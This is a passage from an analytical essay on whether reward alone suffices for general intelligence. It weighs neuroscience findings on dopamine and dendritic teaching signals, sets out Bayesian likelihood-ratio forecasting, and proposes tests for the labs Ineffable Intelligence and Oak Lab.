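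In the cortex, it is much harder to tell whether a neuron receives its own teaching signal, since researchers rarely know what the neuron ought to do. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this problem by deciding it themselves. They connected eight or ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Half of the neurons, called P+, turned the pattern towards a target angle, and the other half, called P−, turned it away. The mouse got sugar water when

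average activity of P+ − average activity of P−

was high enough. With four neurons in each group, one extra unit of activity in a P+ neuron raises this score by 0.25, and one in a P− neuron lowers it by 0.25. To improve quickly, the two groups need opposite instructions.

The researchers looked for these instructions in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. They measured whether each burst of activity there was larger or smaller than expected from activity near the cell body. Dendritic activity was relatively strong in P+ neurons when the pattern was moving towards the target, and in P− neurons when the pattern was moving away. All six mice showed this difference. A broadcast signal would have changed both groups in the same direction.

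The signals were faint. A classifier using them could predict with 57% accuracy whether a trial was about to succeed, when chance was 50%. When Francioni and colleagues activated inhibitory cells that suppress the dendrites, the opposite signals disappeared and learning suffered. The inhibitory cells also reduced the neurons' overall activity, which might have hindered learning by itself, although the researchers recalibrated the task to allow for this. They also acknowledge that the dendritic activity may partly reflect the neurons' ongoing work, not instructions for changing their connections.

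Mark Harnett led the study, which *Nature* published in February 2026. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, he explains that learning from dopamine is inefficient because all the neurons get the same signal. Suppose N neurons vary independently and contribute equally to a score. The correlation between any one neuron and the score is then 1/√N, and the number of trials needed to detect a neuron's contribution grows in proportion to N. Going from eight neurons to a million lowers the correlation from 0.35 to 0.001 and requires about 125,000 times as many trials.

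A vector signal, which gives different parts of a learner different instructions, avoids this problem. But a learner can compute a vector signal from a single reward. Reward-trained networks such as AlphaZero's do this when they use gradients to adjust each weight. In Harnett's experiment, too, the opposite instructions served a single reward that the researchers had defined. The experiment is evidence against a single broadcast signal inside the brain, but not against a single reward as the goal.

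### Doubts about the prediction-error account

Some neuroscientists question whether dopamine signals reward prediction errors even in simple reward learning. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine keeps rising as rats approach a reward they fully expect, when the prediction error should be zero. Dudhabhate and Costa explain that the standard theory can account for this if the animal's estimate of value rises steeply enough near the goal.

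A result from 2026 is harder to accommodate. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a tone predicted sugar water. Only the gap between trials differed from group to group:

| Gap between trials | Average trials needed to learn | Trials × gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
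| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |

The mice took about an hour and a half to learn in every case, even with nine out of ten trials removed. Standard models predict that more trials in the same time will produce more learning. Making the learning rate proportional to the gap could reconcile those models with the result, but nothing in the standard theory predicts that rule.

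Burke and colleagues favour a retrospective theory, in which each reward triggers learning about which cues tend to come before it. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken a learned association more when they arrive without a cue than when a second cue signals them, and they take this as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the retrospective theory by arguing that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as alike, in which case the theory predicts the same result.

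New evidence also supports the standard theory. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) examined how dopamine neurons respond when researchers stimulate the striatal neurons that connect to them. The response closely matched γ × (present value) − (previous value), which is the temporal difference error without the reward. During long stimulation, for instance, dopamine activity settled slightly below its normal level. The formula predicts this, because a constant value of 1 with γ = 0.9 gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

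Others think dopamine signals something else, or several things at once. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026) reports that dopamine reflects both reward prediction error and the strength of a stimulus, in a balance that differs between brain regions. *The phantastic organ* (2026) argues that dopamine reflects an animal's confidence in its plans. An unexpected reward would raise that confidence, so this account often predicts the same response as the reward prediction error account. But if dopamine reflects confidence, it should also respond to useful information that brings no reward.

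Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal difference account greatly or to abandon it. Neither outcome would settle whether scalar reward suffices. A retrospective learner still learns from reward, so Burke's result challenges a particular algorithm rather than the idea of learning from reward. The result also shows that anyone comparing animals with artificial agents should record elapsed time as well as the number of trials.

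### Learning without reward and skill without learning

In 1930, long before anyone could record dopamine, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik found that rats can learn a maze without being rewarded with food. They ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end and made steadily fewer wrong turns. Another never found food and improved only slightly. A third found food only from the eleventh day on. Its errors dropped sharply the next day, and it soon did at least as well as the group that had always found food.

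These rats had evidently learned the layout of the maze while they were getting no food there, which psychologists call latent learning. The slight improvement in the rats that never found food suggests that the maze did offer some other reward, such as satisfying their curiosity or being taken out at the end. But such a reward doesn't easily explain how the third group learned so much about the route to a place where they had never been fed. Along with the neutral cues in Costa's experiment, this makes the permissive reading a better description of rats than the strict one.

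Animals also have skills they never had to learn. Oldfield mice dig long burrows with an escape tunnel, while closely related deer mice dig short burrows without one. Young mice raised by the other species still dig the kind of burrow their own species digs.

In "A critique of pure learning" (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour depends more on such innate structure than on clever learning. But the genome can't store this structure as a wiring diagram. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of at most 2 bits each, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. A brain with 10¹¹ neurons has at least 10¹⁴ connections, and specifying which neuron each one leads to takes about 37 bits. The full diagram would need at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

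Zador concludes that genes must encode compact rules for growing circuits, and that this need for compactness favours rules that work in many situations. This is compatible with Hinton's argument that perception must supply most of the information, because the genetic rules can lay out a circuit that experience then adjusts.

The limit on the genome gives some support to Silver and colleagues' argument that no agent can be born knowing everything it needs. But the genome's rules may matter far more than their size suggests. A newborn animal has senses, reflexes, drives and a learning system that suit its way of life, and much of this is a prior under the counting rule. So a squirrel that learns to outwit its rivals doesn't show what reward can teach an agent that starts with almost nothing.

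### From what brains use to what intelligence needs

An animal that became generally competent with reward as its only teaching signal would prove that such learning can work. Finding many teaching signals in a brain proves much less, only that evolution used them. An animal has one life, slow neurons and limited food, and it can't practise on anything like AlphaZero's scale. Evolution would favour a signal that halved learning time, even if reward alone would eventually have taught the same thing.

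Many of the signals also don't need a source other than reward:

| Signal | What an agent needs to compute it | Which reading allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with different degrees of optimism or patience | Its rewards | Both |
| Action prediction errors | Its own actions | Both |
| Neuron-specific signals that serve one reward | Its reward and each neuron's effect on it | Both |
| Errors about neutral events | Its observations | Permissive only |
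| Movement errors | Its observations and an intended result | Permissive only, with a prior if the target is innate |
| Separate errors for food and water | A separate measure of each | Neither as a set of rewards, unless the agent developed them itself |

Even a complicated dopamine signal may come from one reward combined with a good model of the world. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) gave mice two options, with a hidden state that switched at random. The mice's dopamine matched reward prediction errors best when the researchers assumed the mice were estimating the hidden state. If a mouse is 90% sure the left option is the good one, and the good option pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, it expects 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 from going left, so a reward of 1 produces an error of 0.26. If it were only 50% sure,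 the same reward would produce an error of 0.5. A researcher who ignored the mouse's beliefs might mistake this difference for a second signal.

Supporters of reward can also argue that evolution is the outer loop Byrnes described. Animals with useful inner signals left more offspring, so reproductive success alone could have produced those signals. Oh and colleagues provide a small artificial example, in which an outer search discovered learning rules with useful inner targets.

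This argument helps the hypothesis less than it may seem to. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to produce these brains, so its success doesn't show that a designer could carry out the same search. If reproductive success counts as the reward, it also produced bacteria and oak trees, which don't have brains. Its effects depended heavily on each lineage's existing traits and way of life, which is a problem for the claim that rewards reliably lead to intelligence.

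Brains may be more useful as a source of designs. In *What's Next if Reward is Enough?*, Rajagopal (2023) accepts the hypothesis as a framework and looks to animals for details it leaves open, including the reward function, the learning algorithm and the role of curiosity.

### Findings that could tell the views apart

Brain research would count heavily against the strict reading only if it identified a teaching signal that an animal can't derive from reward, and showed that removing the signal abolishes a general ability. Prediction errors about neutral events are the best candidate. Researchers could suppress dopamine in young rats only when a neutral event surprised them, leaving their responses to reward intact. They would then give these rats much more rewarded practice than normal rats get, and later test them on unfamiliar mazes, detours and social problems.

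If the rats caught up, the signal would only have sped up their learning. If they levelled off far below normal rats on every kind of test, rats would need the signal. Other learners might not, because a rat's brain evolved with the signal in place, just as DreamerV2's designers built it around image prediction. Researchers would then have to check whether artificial agents designed to learn without the signal had the same deficit.

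A signal can be important without passing this test. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum. She had learned to walk and speak, though late, and her movements were unsteady and her speech slurred. Her case suggests that other parts of a developing brain can make up for much of the loss, so removing a signal from an adult animal may exaggerate how much learning depends on it.

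Harnett's method could be used to test whether a signal comes from reward. After a mouse had learned the task, researchers could swap the roles of the P+ and P− neurons and change nothing else. If the dendritic signals reversed as the mouse relearned the task, they would depend on what currently earned reward. If they stayed the same however long the mouse practised, they would have some other source, and researchers could then test whether the mouse could learn without them.

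## Turning tests into forecasts and weighing the results

No single experiment on brains, games or language models can settle whether reward suffices, so a tester has to combine many results of uneven quality. The usual method is to assign each view a starting probability, then adjust it after every result according to how well each view predicted it.

### Updating on a result

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if one view is right, divided by its probability if the rival view is right. The arithmetic is simplest with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 30% is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. After each result,

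new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that a forecaster gives the permissive reading a probability of 30%. For this purpose it has to be a definite claim, for example that an agent with one reward as its goal and no human data can become generally competent with an amount of compute that someone could supply. The forecaster then learns of four results:

| Result | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
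|---|---|---|---|
| Agents fail to learn to read signs | 0.5 | 0.21 | 18% |
| Agents learn to copy experts | 2 | 0.43 | 30% |
| An agent masters another board game | 1.2 | 0.51 | 34% |
| Agents invent a rich language | 8 | 4.11 | 80% |

Together, the first three results move the forecast by only four percentage points, although each might have made headlines. The last result moves it by 46 points because it was unlikely under the rival hypotheses.

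A ratio of 8 could arise as follows. The forecaster thinks the language experiment has an 80% chance of succeeding if the permissive reading is right. If that reading is wrong, one of three rivals is right, and the forecaster gives human data a 50% chance, innate structure 30% and several rewards 20%. The forecaster puts the experiment's chance of success at 5% under human data and 15% under each of the other two. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 10%, and 80% divided by 10% is 8.

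A forecaster who put that average at 25% would get a ratio of 3.2 and end at 62%. People who disagree about the result can argue about that one number if they wrote it down before the experiment. They should also work out what a failure would mean. Here, a failure would have a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, and would lower the forecast from 34% to 10%.

### Studies that share a benchmark

Multiplying ratios is correct only if the studies are independent, meaning someone who already knew which view was right could not use one result to predict the next. Studies on the same benchmark usually do not meet this condition.

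Repeated successes on similar tests may provide no more evidence than one. Suppose that five teams train agents on the same set of games and all succeed. Taken alone, each success has a probability of 80% under the permissive reading and 40% under its rivals, a ratio of 2. But if the games suit this kind of agent, then once one team has succeeded, the other four might each have a 95% chance of success whichever view is right. Their ratios are then 1, so the combined ratio is still 2, and a 30% forecast should rise only to 46%. Treating the five successes as independent would give a combined ratio of 32 and raise the forecast to 93%.

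We can correct for this by asking how probable each new result is given the earlier ones. Much of the evidence about reward needs this correction, since MuZero, EfficientZero, DreamerV2 and Disco57 all played Atari games. The same problem arises when teams share a base model, a simulator or code. One success in an unrelated kind of world would be stronger evidence than the last four successes in the example combined.

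### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is planning something close to a direct test. Its investors Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it is building a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. In an October podcast (Sequoia Capital, 2026), Silver and his co-founder Lasse Espeholt say they want an agent that starts knowing nothing to discover science, mathematics and language for itself. Silver argues that reasoning in human language limits an agent rather than giving it a foundation, and he expects strong evidence within a year and superintelligence within three.

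Ineffable Intelligence's agents will learn in simulated worlds that the company calls crucibles. FutureSearch's *In which domain will Ineffable Intelligence's first headline public result be* (2026) describes these as physics simulations on the scale of a massive online game, with millions of interacting agents. The objectives are simple, and the founders hope that trade, communication and tool use will emerge. The plan resembles the hide-and-seek experiment on a far larger scale. The reading of the hypothesis that it tests will depend on whether the agents also learn by predicting their observations.

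The company has the people and money for a serious attempt. Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the machine-discovered learning rules, runs reinforcement learning there. Wojciech Czarnecki, who studied teams of competing agents at DeepMind, oversees the science (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). Investors put in $1.1 billion in April 2026, in Europe's largest seed round. In June, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By mid-November it had published only an introductory note, in January, and no papers, benchmark results or demonstrations.

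Sutton started Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed, after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies. In the announcement, Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Sutton and Javed want an agent that never stops learning from its own experience. They aim to build a mind in five to ten years that has a trillion parameters and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Oak Lab's public statements so far describe aims rather than results. The best published support for its approach is the work on continual backpropagation, which predates the lab.

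The two founders disagree about simulation. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations always need updating. Sutton would not be satisfied with an agent that became highly capable in simulation until it could also cope outside it. Success at Oak Lab would mainly show that continual learning is efficient enough to be practical. It would help test whether reward suffices only if the lab also disclosed every other signal the agent had received.

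### Forecasts of a first result

The forecasting company FutureSearch has twice estimated when Ineffable will publish something and what it will concern. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* gave a median date of February 2028. FutureSearch's *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026) brought this forward in November, mainly because of Silver's prediction on the podcast:

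| | Earlier forecast | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of first public result | February 2028 | 15 November 2027 |
| 80% range | February 2027 to June 2030 | February 2027 to January 2030 |
| First headline result in games or simulated worlds | 33% | 50% |
| In mathematics | 18% | 11% |
| In software | 10% | 5% |
| In robotics | 5% | 3% |
| No headline result by the end of 2028 | 23% | 25% |

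These forecasts are about what the company will publish, not whether its approach works. A workshop paper or a benchmark of its computing cluster would count as a first result, but either would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Even impressive game play might be weak evidence. In a November 2026 conversation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, during 2027. If systems that learned from human data can do that, winning at games will no longer distinguish between the views. The relevant evidence would be that Ineffable's agent had won without such data.

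### Why silence is weak evidence

A lab might well stay quiet whether its approach had failed or was working. FutureSearch points out that Ineffable's cluster came online only in June 2026, that new training worlds take a year or two to mature, and that Silver has tended to prefer one big announcement to several small ones. With $1.1 billion, the company also has little need to impress investors soon. Safe Superintelligence, a richer lab with a different approach, has published nothing in more than two years.

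Suppose Ineffable had a 10% chance of publishing something by now if the permissive reading is right, and a 5% chance if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio for its having published nothing is then 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which lowers a 30% forecast to 29%.

The lack of a headline result will become stronger evidence against the permissive reading as time passes. FutureSearch gives a 25% chance that there will be none by the end of 2028, which might combine a 15% chance if the permissive reading is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.5, and having no result by that date would lower the forecast that the permissive reading is right from 30% to 18%. A published experiment in which well-resourced agents stopped improving would lower it more.

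### Six questions to forecast

A good forecasting question specifies exactly who decides the answer and how. For example, FutureSearch (2026) asks when a new lab will first have a frontier model, and defines the answer as the date the lab enters the top five of a named public index. If the lab keeps its model private, credible reporting and at least one independent expert assessment can establish the date instead.

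The six questions below follow the counting rule. Unless otherwise noted, agents may use only what the permissive reading allows, and the ban on human data also covers the output of any model trained on such data. The developers must freeze the world, the rewards and the network design before outsiders write the final tests.

1. By 31 December 2028, will agents acquire a usable language in a simulated world? They must use at least 1,000 distinct messages and act correctly on 80% of new three-part combinations of them, but on no more than 20% when testers shuffle the messages. They may not receive a bonus for communicating. The answer is yes if a team publishes the result with its code and an unconnected team repeats it. A yes would be strong support for the permissive reading, since Capone's best reward-trained code stopped growing at about 50 messages. A no would mean little unless someone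 had made a serious attempt.

2. By 31 December 2029, will a theorem prover that has never seen human mathematics match one that has? Researchers would run the comparison proposed in the section on language models, in which one model pretrains on randomly generated proofs instead of human writing. Both models would use the same proof checker and the same total compute, and train until they stopped improving. The self-taught model must prove at least 90% as many of 500 theorems that outside mathematicians choose after training. Published proofs that pass the checker would decide the answer. A yes would remove much of the case for human data. A no from a completed comparison would suggest that human mathematics supplies something that reward couldn't replace at that scale.

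3. By 31 December 2027, will an agent trained only on reward catch up with an otherwise identical agent that also predicts its observations? It must reach 95% of the other agent's final score in eight of ten visually complex worlds with rare rewards. Researchers may retune it and give it ten times the compute. A comparison registered in advance, with public learning curves, would decide. A yes would favour the strict reading over the permissive one, and a no would do the reverse. Neither would say much about human data.

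4. By 31 December 2028, will unrelated rewards produce similar abilities? Researchers would run the ten-reward experiment proposed earlier, in a world where tool use, imitation and memory can each raise the return by at least 20% under every reward. Agents trained on at least seven of the rewards must then pass the same tests of all three abilities, run by an outside team. A yes would support the robustness claim. A no from a completed experiment would suggest that designers contribute a great deal by choosing the reward.

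5. By 13 October 2027, a year after Silver's prediction, will Ineffable show that one agent's skills transfer widely? A single trained agent must solve at least 50 of 100 unfamiliar tasks written by outsiders, when an untrained copy with the same amount of practice solves fewer than 10. A paper with enough detail to check would decide, or signed reports from two independent researchers if the agent stays private. A yes would be impressive evidence of general competence without human data. A no would mostly reflect the company's timetable and its taste for secrecy.

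6. By 31 December 2030, will an Oak Lab agent learn continuously for 90 days on a robot, using no more than 20 watts on average for its computation? On the last day, it must learn an unfamiliar task as fast as a new copy does and keep 90% of its scores from the first month. Power logs and an outside test would decide. A yes would show that continual learning in the real world is practical, which bears on the feasibility claim. A no would be weak evidence, because the lab's own target may be a decade away.

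A forecaster might give the questions these probabilities:

| Question | Views compared | Chance of yes under each | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable language | Permissive / rivals | 25% / 3% | 8.3 | 0.77 |
| Proofs without human mathematics | Permissive / human data | 20% / 4% | 5 | 0.83 |
| Reward-only agent catches up | Strict / permissive | 60% / 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated rewards, similar abilities | Permissive / several rewards | 30% / 10% | 3 | 0.78 |
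| Ineffable's agent transfers | Permissive / rivals | 15% / 3% | 5 | 0.88 |
| Oak Lab's agent keeps learning | Permissive / rivals | 20% / 15% | 1.3 | 0.94 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the lopsided pattern is hard to avoid. A question with a deadline can resolve no because nobody ran the experiment, so a no is much weaker evidence than a yes. Forecasters can fix this by adding a condition, such as "if a team trains agents in this world with at least a stated amount of compute". The language question would then return to the earlier figures of 80% and 10%, and a no would have a ratio of 0.22.

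Multiplying all six ratios together would also be a mistake, because the results may not be independent. If Ineffable's agents invented a language and then used it to solve unfamiliar tasks, the same breakthrough would count as evidence on two of the questions.

### The 1911 test

The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had proposed a very different test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

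This is an excellent test of discovery because it has a definite answer. A successful theory would have to explain why Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers already knew that figure in 1911. The theory would also have to predict that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, roughly twice the value Einstein published that year. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry he would need.

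It is hard to keep later knowledge out of the test. A 1905 textbook may survive only in an edition with a modern preface, and anyone who asks the system to reconcile gravity with relativity has already told it which problem to solve. If the developers sample a million theories and a physicist picks out the right one, the physicist deserves much of the credit for the discovery. The rules should therefore fix the prompts and the number of attempts, and require the system to choose its own best theory.

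The 1911 test can provide only indirect evidence about reward. Any system that takes it has learned from human text, so neither reading covers such a system. Success would show that a system can go well beyond its text, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 already do. As with those proofs, developers would have to give the base model the same test to learn what reward training contributed, and even that comparison wouldn't show whether reward could have replaced the human text.

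The test bears on an argument Silver makes in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. He imagines releasing a language model in a society that believes the world is flat, and says it would remain a flat-earther if it couldn't interact with the world, even if it kept improving its own code. But that society's texts might describe ships that disappear hull first, just as the texts of 1911 recorded Mercury's orbit. A model that derived general relativity from old measurements would show that text can contain enough evidence to overturn what its writers believed.

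A version closer to the permissive reading would replace the text with a simulated solar system that obeys Einstein's equations. An agent with no human data could point telescopes, time orbits and earn reward for accurate navigation. It would pass if, in new systems, it correctly predicted orbits that Newton's theory gets wrong. The designers would have to make the small errors in Newton's theory reduce the reward, or the agent would have no incentive to improve on it.

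### How these forecasts fail

People may change the criteria after seeing the result. "Strong evidence within a year" has no threshold, so supporters and critics of Ineffable could both claim to have been right in October 2027. A numerical threshold can also change meaning if the test is rescaled. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* notes that a model from Thinking Machines scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index at its release but about 25 after the index was rebased. If a forecast had required a score of at least 40, the same model would have passed before the change and failed after it. The forecast question should specify the version of the test or use a rank instead of a score.

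Human input can also enter unnoticed. FutureSearch suggests that Ineffable may use coding agents to speed up its own work. Using a language model to write a physics engine does little to compromise the test, but using one to design the agents' problems or score their behaviour brings in human knowledge. People also bring it in when they adjust a world until its agents begin to trade. Developers should log every change to the worlds and every model they used, and outsiders should repeat the final tests in a world that the developers did not build.

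Unreported failures can make a lucky result look decisive. Suppose that an ability appears in 80% of worlds if the permissive reading is right, and by luck in 5% if it is wrong. One success in one world then has a likelihood ratio of 16. But if a lab tries 20 worlds and reports only that at least one succeeded, luck alone would produce such a report 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the ratio drops to about 1.6. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts as well as the successes, and a lab can make that number credible by registering each large run before it starts.

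Finally, an experiment may use too little compute to be decisive. FutureSearch's median estimate is that Ineffable will have 0.16 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2028, while OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards 10 gigawatts. Nobody knows how much a superlearner would need. If the language experiment has a one in five chance of having enough compute, and can't succeed without it, its chance of success falls from 80% to 16% under the permissive reading and from 10% to 2% under the rivals. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.84/0.98, or 0.86, instead of 0.22, and lowers the forecast from 34% to 31% instead of to 10%. Testers can narrow this uncertainty by running the experiment at several scales and fitting a curve, as in ScaleRL. If larger runs keep doing better, the failure is weak evidence about whether reward suffices.
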